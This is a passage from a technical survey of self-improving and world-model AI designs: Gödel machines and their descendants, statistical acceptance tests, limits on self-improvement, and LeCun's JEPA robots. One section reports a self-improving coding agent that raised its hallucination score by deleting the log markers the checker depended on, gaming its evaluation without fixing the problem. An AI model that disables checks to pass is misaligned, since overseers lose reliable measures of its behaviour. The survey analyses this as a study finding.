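Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements because it cannot prove that they are improvements. Rice's theorem also rules out a general procedure for deciding any non-trivial question about what programs compute. Schmidhuber replies that this theorem concerns infinite domains, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its limited lifetime.

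Löb's theorem is a more specific obstacle. A rewritten machine will also act on proofs, so before switching to it, the present machine would have to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove "if this statement is provable here, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. A machine that requires such a proof therefore cannot approve a successor that uses the same logic, even if the successor differs from it only slightly.

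Bas Steunebrink, a researcher in Schmidhuber's group, tried to build the proof-based machine and described his progress to Muehlhauser (2013) in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. His system, Sleight, lets running code inspect and change its own variables and pending operations. It divides all work into tiny blocks and can interrupt itself between any two, about 50 million times a second on an ordinary desktop computer. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved.

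Steunebrink had not finished the proving part. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight runs, so that a program inside it could reason about them, and he listed Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. He also did not know how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally assume that the thing they reason about does not change, whereas a Gödel machine has to reason about running code that includes the prover itself. In case this approach failed, he was also working on a system that would grow from a small seed program under human teaching. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes a feasible Gödel machine as elusive until powerful language-model agents arrived, and the best-known of those agents do not use proofs.

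### The Darwin Gödel Machine, step by step

Other systems let a language model rewrite the program around it before Zhang and colleagues built their prototype, the Darwin Gödel Machine. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one of them, Gödel Agent, which changes its own code while running. Another, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, edits its full codebase. The Darwin Gödel Machine's main addition is an archive of past versions, which it searches in a way modelled on biological evolution.

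The archive starts with one simple coding agent made up of a frozen language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), a prompt, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each iteration follows the same steps.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance rises with its benchmark score and falls with the number of working offspring it already has. Every agent keeps some chance, so a weak one can still become a parent.
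2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's attempts at the benchmark and proposes one new feature. The system turns the proposal into a programming task.
3. The parent carries out the task on a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python software projects, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to a total of 200.
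5. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent. The system discards it otherwise.

A Gödel machine would accept only changes it had proved to be improvements, but the archive here depends on keeping some changes that lower the score. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. A rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

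The language model is frozen, so the agent can change only its tools, prompts and workflow. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training code and train a new model, but they left this out because of its cost. The archive procedure, the benchmark and its scoring also stay fixed. The agent writes the code for each change, but a handwritten procedure that it cannot edit determines what the change should be.

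### What 80 iterations achieved

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 20.0%. On the full set of Polyglot, a benchmark of smaller exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. This gain was smaller than the one on the subset that guided the search. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

The changes were ones a human engineer might make. The best agents could view a chosen range of lines instead of a whole file, and edit by replacing specific text. They also made several attempts at a task and asked a language model to pick the best one. Their performance roughly matched that of the best open-source, human-designed agent whose score the SWE-bench team had checked.

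Zhang and colleagues ran two ablations. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so better coding agents never produced new versions. Scores rose at first, then levelled off. The other removed the archive, so the system always modified its latest working version, and a single bad edit made all later progress harder. The full system outscored the two ablated versions on both benchmarks. The first ablation matters more for the idea behind the Gödel machine because it suggests that the agents became better at improving agents as well as at solving the benchmark.

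They also tested whether the improvements would carry over to other conditions.

| Test of the evolved agent | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini in place of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, with the agent evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

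The first three rows are good evidence that the search found generally useful tools and habits. The last row is weak evidence because a gain of 4.5 percentage points on 200 tasks is only nine tasks, and chance alone often produces a difference of about that size.

These scores are now out of date. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports results for GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of long engineering tasks. With only a minimal program around it, the model solved 83.0% of held-out tasks when set to reason at length, and the best evolved program raised this to 85.7%. At the lowest reasoning setting, the gain was larger, from 68.8% to 82.1%. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison with the 2025 scores is rough, but better software around the model now seems to add much less when the model already reasons at length.

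### A higher score from removing the detector

Zhang and colleagues also tried using the loop to reduce hallucination, a safety problem that in a coding agent can mean reporting the output of a tool it never ran. They scored agents with a check that relied on markers in the agents' logs. One run raised its score by removing the markers, which prevented the check from detecting hallucinations but didn't fix the problem.

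An agent can do this without intending to deceive. The loop favours agents with higher scores as parents, so an edit that raises the score by disabling a check spreads just as well as one that solves the problem. Such edits also fit poorly with the researchers' report of no harmful behaviour. Their archive did record every code change, so a person can trace these edits afterwards.

Going back to proofs would not have prevented it. If a Gödel machine's utility function were the output of that same check, the machine could in principle prove that removing the markers raised its utility, and then remove them. The problem is what the score measures, as with the AIXI-style agent that went to the tile altering its perceptions. A proof would help only if the utility function described what the researchers wanted.

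### Four successors

Later systems change different parts of the loop. The fourth system in the table is a rule for accepting changes that works with any method of proposing them.

| System | What it changes | What it leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | Judges a possible parent by how its descendants do | The language model, the benchmark and the search rules |
| Hyperagents | Lets the agent edit the procedure that proposes changes | The language model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents |
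| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Replaces the evaluator at intervals | The human-labelled or objective data used to compare evaluators, and the scoring software |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | Accepts a change only if it passes a statistical test within a total error budget | The evaluator, access to the test data and the record of the budget |

#### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that a coding agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. Their system therefore pools the results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its children together solve 12 of 60, while agent B solves 24 of 60 and its children 36 of 60. A's own score is higher, 50% against 40%, but its pooled rate is 42 of 120, or 35%, against 60 of 120, or 50%, for B, so the system is more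 likely to develop B further.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates creating agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives each new agent a batch of tasks at once, so it keeps testing an agent that has failed nine in a row. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time and can return to an older agent that looks more promising. On SWE-bench, it found a better agent than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, with 2.38 times less computing time.

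Wang, Piękos and colleagues, who include Schmidhuber, prove that a system could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it knew exactly how good each agent's best descendant would turn out to be. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, that every modification uses one unit of the budget and that proofs use none. Those assumptions remove much of what made the original problem hard, since Schmidhuber's machine has a single life and every step of its proof search uses resources. The prototype also has to estimate how good an agent's descendants will be from the average success of those found so far. The theorem therefore gives a reason to consider descendants, but does not make the prototype's choices optimal.

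#### Letting the agent edit its own improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at improving itself. This holds only because the agent modifies itself by programming. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author, removes this dependence by putting two agents in one editable program. One does the task, and the other modifies both. The system can now also revise the step that decides what to improve, which was handwritten in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

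On Polyglot, the new system gained about as much as its predecessor, although nobody had tailored it to programming. It did better than its predecessor at reviewing research papers and designing reward functions for robots, and these gains persisted on held-out tasks. It also added features to itself, including a lasting memory and a way to track performance.

The best evidence that the system learned something about improvement itself comes from a transfer test. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took agents evolved on paper review and robotics and had them produce new agents to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The transferred agents were good at this from the start. An ablation showed that nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes modifications, and very little from the part that does the task. The researchers do not claim that improvement speeds up or continues without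 limit, because they ran the system on a finite set of tasks with frozen models and a fixed evaluation.

#### Letting the evaluator change

Some work, such as writing scientific papers, has no automatic test of quality, so a system that learns to do it needs a judge. A judge that never changes keeps the same weaknesses, so the Red Queen Gödel Machine lets the judge improve too. The system is named after the biological hypothesis that every species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

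Iacob and colleagues divide the search into periods. Within each period, one frozen language-model judge grades all the work, so the scores are comparable. New judges evolve alongside it, and the researchers compare them on separate cases with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, the best judge replaces the old one, and the system deletes every score that depended on the old judge.

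Changing the judge during evolution can correct a bias. A reviewer that evolved under a fixed evaluation accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. To counter this, Iacob and colleagues collected the AI-written papers that the outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded its replacements for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds of paper at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the human decisions.

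The evidence that this produces better work is mixed. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the new system's papers, compared with 21.8% for a version with fixed judges. One reviewer accepted 5% of the new system's papers and another accepted 86%, and no human reviewed any of them. In writing mathematical proofs, the new system averaged 4.33 points out of 7, against 4.07 for an existing human-designed method. That gap was smaller than the statistical error, and it disappeared when the researchers left their own grader out of the panel. In programming, the new system solved 82.1% of the held-out DeepSWE tasks and the version with fixed judges solved 75.0%. The reported scores of the two evolved coders at different reasoning settings correspond to 21, 22, 23 and 24 tasks out of 28. If the test set is that small, the new system's lead is two tasks.

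#### Putting a limit on mistakes

None of these three systems bounds the chance of accepting a useless change. Suppose an agent tries 80 changes that do nothing, and accepts each one that passes a test with a 5% false-positive rate. The chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.95^{80}$, or about 98%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the whole run a single error budget. The first version of their method spends a total risk $\delta$ by allowing test number $t$ a false-alarm rate of

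$$\alpha_t = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 t^2}$$

The sum $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \cdots$ equals $\pi^2/6$, so the allowances never total more than $\delta$, however many tests are run. With $\delta = 0.05$, the allowance is about 0.030 for the first proposed change, 0.008 for the second and 0.0003 for the tenth. A rejected change uses up its allowance just as an accepted one does. The revised version of the paper uses $\delta/[t(t+1)]$ instead, which also keeps the total within $\delta$ and gives 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.00045 for the same three tests.

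These limits are strict for a benchmark of 200 tasks. Suppose a new agent solves 20 tasks that the old one failed and fails 10 that the old one solved, a gain of 5 percentage points. If the two agents were equally good, the chance of a split at least this favourable would be 0.049, so the change would fail under either schedule even if it were the first one proposed. If it were the tenth, and the agents still disagreed on 30 tasks, it would need a split of 25 to 5, a gain of 10 points.

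If the tests are valid, the chance of ever accepting a change that does not improve the score is at most $\delta$. This guarantee is weaker than a Gödel machine's. It covers one chosen score rather than all future reward, it does not limit how much harm a mistaken change could do, and it does not ensure progress, since a system that rejects every change satisfies it. It also assumes that the agent cannot alter the test, and the run with the missing markers violated that assumption.

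Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small problem in numerical integration, with 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds. Accepting whatever looked better on eight sampled tasks led to at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. With the error budget, no run accepted such a change, and the final success rate was slightly higher (77.7% against 75.8%), but the method needed about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test on each change also made no mistakes and needed fewer evaluations than the budget. In a set of artificial problems, the budget cut the share of runs with a mistake from 3.35–3.95% to at most 0.20%. Nearly all of the mistakes it avoided were changes that made no difference, and the system performed worse in the end because it had rejected more real improvements. The experiments support checking promising changes on fresh data, but they do not yet show much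 benefit from sharing one budget across the run.

They also ran a short demonstration on an image classifier. The first proposed change, further training at a lower learning rate, raised accuracy by 11.9 points on 25,000 fresh draws from a pool of test images, and the system accepted it. The second scored 0.4 points higher on the images used to choose it, but on fresh draws the changed classifier got 401 images right that its parent got wrong and 405 wrong that its parent got right, so the system kept the parent.

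### What no test can guarantee

A perfect test would accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such test can exist if an agent can be any program. Let a program score 1 if it prints 1, and 0 if it prints anything else or runs forever. Suppose that a test always gives a verdict and is never wrong, and that the current agent scores 0. A new agent could run the test on itself, then print 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it. The test would be wrong either way, because the new agent is an improvement only if the test rejects it.

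A randomized test that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible. So is a procedure that only has to find one improvement in any list of proposals that contains one, because the source of the proposals can include an agent built to defeat that procedure. Moser and his co-authors have machine-checked the main theorems.

The result does not contradict the Gödel machine, which avoids mistakes by rejecting every improvement that it cannot prove. The Statistical Gödel Machine similarly gives up some improvements to avoid mistakes, while the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps changes that may be worse. As Moser and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem about tests is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, so Schmidhuber's reply that real machines have limited lives applies to it too. They show that a perfect test exists if each agent runs for a limited time and the list of proposals is finite,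 because one can run them all and compare the results.

But that test is perfect only for the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of changes in which every step raises the limited score and lowers the true one. For example, each new version of an agent might solve one more benchmark task but gain one more fault that appears only after the time limit. The test would correctly accept every version by the limited score, even though the agent was getting steadily worse.

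Self-modification can also undermine learning from data. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, consider a learner that can enlarge the set of rules it can represent. They measure the set's size by its capacity, the largest number of examples for which it can fit every possible labelling. Suppose the learner classifies numbers as positive or negative with a polynomial, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves the fit to its data. With 100 different examples, it can reach degree 99, which is enough to fit any labels. If the labels were coin flips, it would classify its data perfectly but be right half the time on new cases, although each change had looked like an improvement.

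Wang, Dorchen and Jin prove that guarantees of learning from a limited number of examples, whatever the source of the data, survive self-modification exactly when there is a fixed bound on the capacity of every version the learner could become. Changing how the learner searches a fixed set of rules preserves these guarantees, but enlarging the set without limit does not. They propose accepting a change only if it improves performance on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a cap that depends on the amount of data. The guarantee requires validation examples that are independent of the training data, and choices that depend on earlier validation results can break it unless the learner corrects for them. The Darwin Gödel Machine has no such cap, and over its 80 iterations it repeatedly chose parents by their scores on the same benchmark tasks.

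## LeCun's autonomous agent: planning with a learned world model

An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine has to run a change to its code to find out whether the change helps. In the physical world, trying things out is often too slow or dangerous, so people rely on prediction. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee knows that tilting it will cause a spill. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent that would learn to make such predictions mostly by observation and choose its actions by comparing their predicted outcomes.

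### Six modules and two ways of acting

The design has six modules. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that each should be differentiable, meaning the agent can calculate how a small change in a module's input would affect the final cost. It can then work backwards from a bad predicted outcome to a better action.

- *Perception* turns images and other sensor data into an estimate of the current state of the world.
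- The *world model* predicts the states that would follow from a proposed series of actions.
- The *cost* module rates how bad a state is. Designers fix one part of it, the intrinsic cost, and it never changes. The other part, the critic, learns to predict the intrinsic cost that lies ahead.
- The *actor* proposes actions.
- The *short-term memory* stores states together with their costs, and the critic learns from these records.
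- The *configurator* sets up the other modules for the task at hand.

The agent can act in two modes. In the fast, reactive mode, the actor chooses an action directly from the perceived state, much as an experienced driver brakes at a red light. In the slow mode, the actor proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the results, and the cost module adds up how bad they are. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total. The agent then carries out the first action or two, observes what happened and plans again. It can also train the fast mode to imitate plans found in the slow mode, so that skills that once needed deliberation become automatic.

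Long plans are harder to make because prediction errors compound and the number of possible plans grows quickly. A task of 16 steps with 10 possible actions at each step has 10¹⁶ possible plans. LeCun proposes a hierarchy of predictions, in which lower levels predict the near future in detail and higher levels predict further ahead but leave out detail. For example, a person planning a trip from New York to Paris first decides to take a taxi to the airport, and thinks about where to hail it only once they reach the street.

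In the 16-step task, a higher level could choose among 10 broad moves for each of four stretches, and a lower level could plan each stretch separately. The planner would compare 10,000 broad plans, then 10,000 detailed plans for each stretch, or 50,000 plans in all. This works only if the higher level picks subgoals that the lower level can reach. Sutton's OaK is meant to reduce the search in a similar way, by planning with learned skills.

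### Predicting a representation, and how it can collapse

More than half of LeCun's paper is about the world model, according to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, and the prototypes have concentrated on it too. Predicting every pixel of a future video frame is wasteful because much of the detail, such as the exact position of each leaf, is unpredictable and irrelevant to choosing an action. LeCun therefore proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An *encoder* turns each image into a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. A *predictor* takes the current embedding and an action, and predicts the embedding of the next image. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the encoder's actual embedding of the next image. Because the encoder is also trained, it can learn to drop unpredictable details.

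It can also drop everything. Suppose that the encoder turns every image $o_t$ into the same two numbers, and that the predictor always outputs those numbers as well:

$$\mathrm{enc}(o_t) = (0,0) \quad \text{for every image } o_t$$

$$\|\mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t) - \mathrm{enc}(o_{t+1})\|^2 = \|(0,0) - (0,0)\|^2 = 0$$

Here $z_t$ is the current embedding and $a_t$ is the action. The prediction loss is zero, but the model has learned nothing and is useless for planning, because every plan appears to end exactly at the goal. Researchers call this *representation collapse*.

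During video pretraining, *V-JEPA 2* prevents collapse with a second copy of the encoder, which produces the targets that the predictor has to match. The copy's weights are a moving average of the main encoder's and are never trained directly, so the targets cannot quickly shift towards whatever is easiest to predict. Collapse would still give zero loss, and *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) notes that theorists only partly understand why training avoids it. When the researchers later train the model on robot data, they freeze the encoder, so the targets are fixed and a constant prediction would not match them.

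Maes and colleagues train the encoder and predictor together from the start and add a penalty for collapse:

$$\text{loss} = \|\hat z_{t+1} - z_{t+1}\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second takes a batch of embeddings $Z$, projects them onto 1,024 random directions, and measures how far the values along each direction are from a bell curve with variance 1. If every image had the same embedding, the variance would be zero in every direction and the penalty would be large. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms and is normally 0.1. An earlier model of the same kind, PLDM, needed seven terms and six weights.

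### V-JEPA 2: from internet video to a robot arm

The V-JEPA 2 encoder has up to a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of video. The researchers hid parts of each clip, and the model predicted the embeddings of the hidden parts from the visible ones. This stage used no action data, so the model could not yet predict the effect of a robot's movement. For that, they trained a new predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a dataset in which people steer a robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts, and the researchers used no rewards or task labels. They call the resulting model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

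The system plans towards a photograph of the desired result. It samples 800 possible movements, predicts the embedding that each would lead to, and measures how far that is from the embedding of the photograph. It then samples new movements around the best ones and repeats this for 10 rounds. This is called the cross-entropy method. The robot makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and starts again. Each decision takes 16 seconds. With these settings, the system plans only one movement ahead, and a movement covers at most about 13 centimetres.

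The researchers tested it on arms in two laboratories whose data is not in Droid, with 10 trials per task in each laboratory. For comparison, they tested Octo, a pretrained model that imitates recorded robot movements, after further training on Droid.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
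| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did at least as well as Octo on every task. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the smaller differences mean little. The robot also did better at picking up and placing the box than at grasping it. Picking up the box requires grasping it, so the two tests probably differed in difficulty.

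In the second laboratory, the researchers also tried Cosmos, a video generation model that they had trained further on Droid. Planning each movement with it took four minutes, even with only 80 samples per round, and it never completed a pick-and-place trial. V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in 80% of trials with the cup and 50% with the box. This supports predicting embeddings instead of images, but the two models also differ in size and training, and the researchers believed they were the first to report controlling a robot with Cosmos.

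For the pick-and-place tasks, the experimenters gave the robot two photographs as subgoals, one of the object in the gripper and one of the object near its destination. The robot switched from the first to the second, and then to a photograph of the finished task, after a fixed number of steps. The experimenters also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which direction each movement will go.

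### LeWorldModel: a small model without pretraining

LeWorldModel has about 15 million parameters, 5 million in the encoder and 10 million in the predictor, and trains on a single graphics processor in a few hours. Maes and colleagues trained a separate model for each of four simulated environments. In Push-T an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, in OGBench-Cube a robot arm moves a cube, in Two-Room an agent goes through a door to reach a target, and in Reacher a two-jointed arm moves into a given pose. The training data are recorded images and actions, without rewards.

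On Push-T, LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, compared with 78% for PLDM and 92% for DINO-WM, which adds a predictor to a frozen image encoder. Each trained model faced the same 50 tasks, so the lead over DINO-WM amounts to about two tasks. LeWorldModel's speed advantage is much clearer, as it completes a plan in under a second, about 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It also represents each image with about 200 times fewer tokens (units of data).

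DINO-WM did slightly better at moving the cube, and both competing methods did better in Two-Room, the simplest environment. Maes and colleagues suggest that SIGReg is a poor fit there because it spreads embeddings over many dimensions, while the position of a dot on a plane has only two.

The pretrained encoder also kept some information that LeWorldModel lost. The researchers trained small networks to read physical quantities from the embeddings in the cube task. For the rotation of the robot's gripper, the correlation between estimated and true values was 0.92 with DINO-WM and 0.21 with LeWorldModel. For joint velocity, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.39. Maes and colleagues think DINO-WM probably did better on these quantities because its encoder had learned from about 124 million images. LeWorldModel was at least as good at locating the cube and the gripper.

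One experiment bears directly on LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. When the researchers also trained LeWorldModel to reconstruct the image, its success rate on Push-T fell from 96% to 86%, perhaps because it used capacity on irrelevant visual detail. In another experiment, they altered recordings partway through and measured the model's error in predicting the next embedding. The error jumped when an object suddenly moved to a random place, but a change of colour had no significant effect.

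Maes and colleagues emphasize that the method needs little tuning. Success on Push-T stayed above 80% for any $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 0.2. The method was more sensitive to other settings, and success fell to 78% without dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

The tasks were short. Each goal was a state from 25 steps later in the same recording, and the planning horizon was also 25 steps. Maes and colleagues name hierarchical planning as the next step.

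### Planning at several time scales

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from researchers at Meta and several universities, reports that V-JEPA 2-AC failed every pick-and-place trial when it was given only the final photograph, without the extra ones. The robot has to move away from the arrangement in the final photograph to fetch the object, and a planner that always tries to get closer to it will not do that.

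The researchers added a second world model that predicts several seconds ahead. It compresses a series of movements into a "macro-action" of four numbers, searches over possible macro-actions, and passes its first predicted state to the original planner as a subgoal. With this addition, the robot placed the cup in 70% of trials and the box in 60%, and success at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%. Most of the remaining failures came from small errors, such as misjudging depth.

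The same approach does not automatically work with every model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) added a higher level to a frozen LeWorldModel, and performance on long tasks did not improve. Freezing cannot fully explain this, because the robot experiment followed V-JEPA 2's training recipe, which also freezes the encoder. A low-level model may need embeddings in which distances usefully guide planning towards a subgoal, and LeWorldModel's single level often lacks these.

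*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, comes closest to the 2022 design. Its model has up to four levels, trained together. Each level has its own embeddings and takes steps twice as long as the level below, and each level's planner gives subgoals to the planner below it.

H-JEPA's clearest gain came in a maze that a simulated four-legged robot navigates from images. LeWorldModel alone succeeded in 18% of trials, while H-JEPA reached 39% with two levels, 73% with three and 63% with four. The upper levels kept the robot's position but dropped the pose of its legs, which changes too quickly to predict far ahead.

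Better distance measurement and splitting the task into subgoals both seem to contribute. At the lowest level, almost every distant place was equally far from the goal in the embeddings, while at higher levels the distance grew steadily along the corridors. When the researchers kept a single-level planner and changed only the embeddings it used to measure distance, the best versions succeeded in 22% to 31% of trials. Splitting the task into subgoals without separate embeddings for each level gave a little over half of H-JEPA's best result. Most of the gain therefore required both mechanisms.

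The hierarchy helped less elsewhere. Higher levels dropped detail only where some things changed much faster than others, which was not the case in Push-T or the cube task. The three-level model did badly on Push-T, probably because many recordings were too short to train it.

Training on real recordings led to another form of collapse. In Droid, the room, lighting and objects differ between recordings but stay much the same within each. An encoder can therefore encode the room and ignore the robot, because the room is easy to predict and differs enough between recordings for the embeddings to satisfy SIGReg. Plans made with such a model were no better than leaving the arm still. Zhang, Terver and colleagues prevented this by also training a network to predict the robot's action from two successive embeddings, which forces the encoder to track the arm. They then found that a second level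 improved the plans, but they only compared planned paths with recorded ones and have not yet tested H-JEPA on a physical robot.

Searching at every level still takes a lot of compute. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reports that the standard planner starts each level with between 25 and 800 random action sequences and refines them in 30 to 90 steps. The paper's method trains a network to propose plans in a single pass and picks the best of several. This is a step towards LeCun's actor, which would learn from planning, although the system still checks the proposals with the world model.

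### What the prototypes have and lack

| Part of the design | V-JEPA 2-AC | LeWorldModel | H-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Frozen video encoder | Small encoder for each environment | An encoder at each level |
| World model | One level | One level | Up to four levels |
| Cost | Distance to a goal image | Distance to a goal image | Distance to a goal image or a predicted subgoal |
| Actor | Search by sampling | Search by sampling | Search using gradients |
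| Short-term memory | Recent frames only | One to three recent frames | Recent states only |
| Configurator | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Fast reactive mode | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The prototypes' cost modules differ from LeCun's design more than the table suggests. None of the three has an intrinsic cost or a critic, and a person always chooses the goal. The prototypes therefore provide no evidence about how an agent with fixed drives of its own would behave, or whether those drives would keep it safe.

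The three prototypes also leave out uncertainty. In LeCun's design, the predictor has an extra input whose different values represent different possible futures. If a cup is wobbling at the edge of a table, the agent should consider both that it will fall and that it will not. The prototypes predict a single embedding, which may be a blend of the two outcomes that matches neither. *VJEPA* (2026) proposes a version that predicts a probability distribution over future embeddings.

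### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun has since left Meta to found AMI, a company that develops world models. It reportedly raised $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He considers language models useful but told an audience in Paris in September 2026 that they are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026).

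One of LeCun's arguments, reported in Kiến Thức's *"Bố già AI" bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, compares the amounts of data that a large language model and a small child learn from. The model might learn from 20 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, at about 3 bytes each, for a total of 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 megabytes of visual data per second, for a total of roughly 100 terabytes. If a small child has seen more data than the largest chatbots have read, text may be too narrow a source for learning how the world works.

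The comparison counts raw bytes, and successive moments of vision are far more repetitive than text. V-JEPA 2 also shows that a large amount of video is not enough by itself. Its million hours of video are more than 60 times a four-year-old's waking life, though at low resolution, and the robot still failed to grasp a box in three trials out of four. Children also act on the world and see what happens, but V-JEPA 2 had only 62 hours of such data.

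Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* reports that LeCun has also argued that a language model is a system with a gigantic memory and good retrieval, not one that invents new solutions. There is now strong evidence against that claim. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Although a mathematician took part, a system that could only retrieve existing text would have been little help with a problem that had been open since 1859.

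LeCun's response, quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), was that there are still no cars that can drive themselves everywhere, although a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old does without training. People replied that driverless cars already carry paying passengers, and that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. The second reply partly supports LeCun, who wants machines to acquire that kind of background knowledge before they learn a particular task. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, takes the opposite view in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*. He argues that models already have enough raw intelligence for other fields and that a lack of knowledge and context held them back.

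A more direct reply is that many large models no longer learn from text alone. A model that also learns to predict images and video may have to represent objects, forces and the effects of actions to predict well, and could then plan with that knowledge. LeCun's side can point to Cosmos's failures and to the drop in LeWorldModel's score when it had to reconstruct images. But LeWorldModel is tiny, and a much larger network might be able to learn both the irrelevant detail and the physics.

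The hierarchical planning experiment on the robot arm allows a rough comparison with π0.5-DROID, a vision-language-action model, which builds on a network pretrained on images and text and produces robot movements. π0.5-DROID placed the cup in 68% of trials and the box in 36%, while the hierarchical version of V-JEPA 2-AC placed them in 70% and 60%. π0.5-DROID received its goal as a written instruction and V-JEPA 2-AC received its goal as a photograph, so the gap on the box may not come from the architecture.

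The researchers also report that their system used about 77 times less training data. It trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings, so the rival's total would be about 10,000 hours. The comparison must therefore leave out the million hours of video used to pretrain V-JEPA 2's encoder. The result suggests that video pretraining can replace a lot of robot data, but it does not rule out that a model pretrained on text and images could learn the same skills.

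JEPAs can also be combined with language models. In *LLM-JEPA*, Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) add a JEPA objective to language model training and report better results than standard training on several datasets, including one of mathematical word problems. *V-JEPA 2* connected its video encoder to a language model, and the combination answered questions about videos better than other models of its size on several benchmarks.

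## Sutton's OaK: learning skills and models from continual experience

V-JEPA 2's video encoder was frozen before it was used to control a robot arm, so the arm's experience could not improve the encoder. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, thinks an agent has to keep learning for as long as it runs. OaK, short for "options and knowledge", is his design for such an agent. It is step eleven of the twelve-step research programme in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), whose early steps concern simple prediction.

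Sutton starts from what he and his former student Khurram Javed call the big world hypothesis. The world contains other agents as complex as the learner, so no agent can model all of it accurately. Each agent has to rely on a rough approximation, and the best approximation depends on which part of the world the agent is in. When the agent moves or the world changes, the agent has to adjust its approximation.

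### Options and why they help planning

An *option* is a way of behaving plus a rule for when to stop. "Go to the door" is an option if it specifies a move for every position in the room and ends at the door. A single action is the simplest option because it stops after one step, so a planner can treat actions and options alike. An option's model predicts the state in which the option will end and the total reward along the way.

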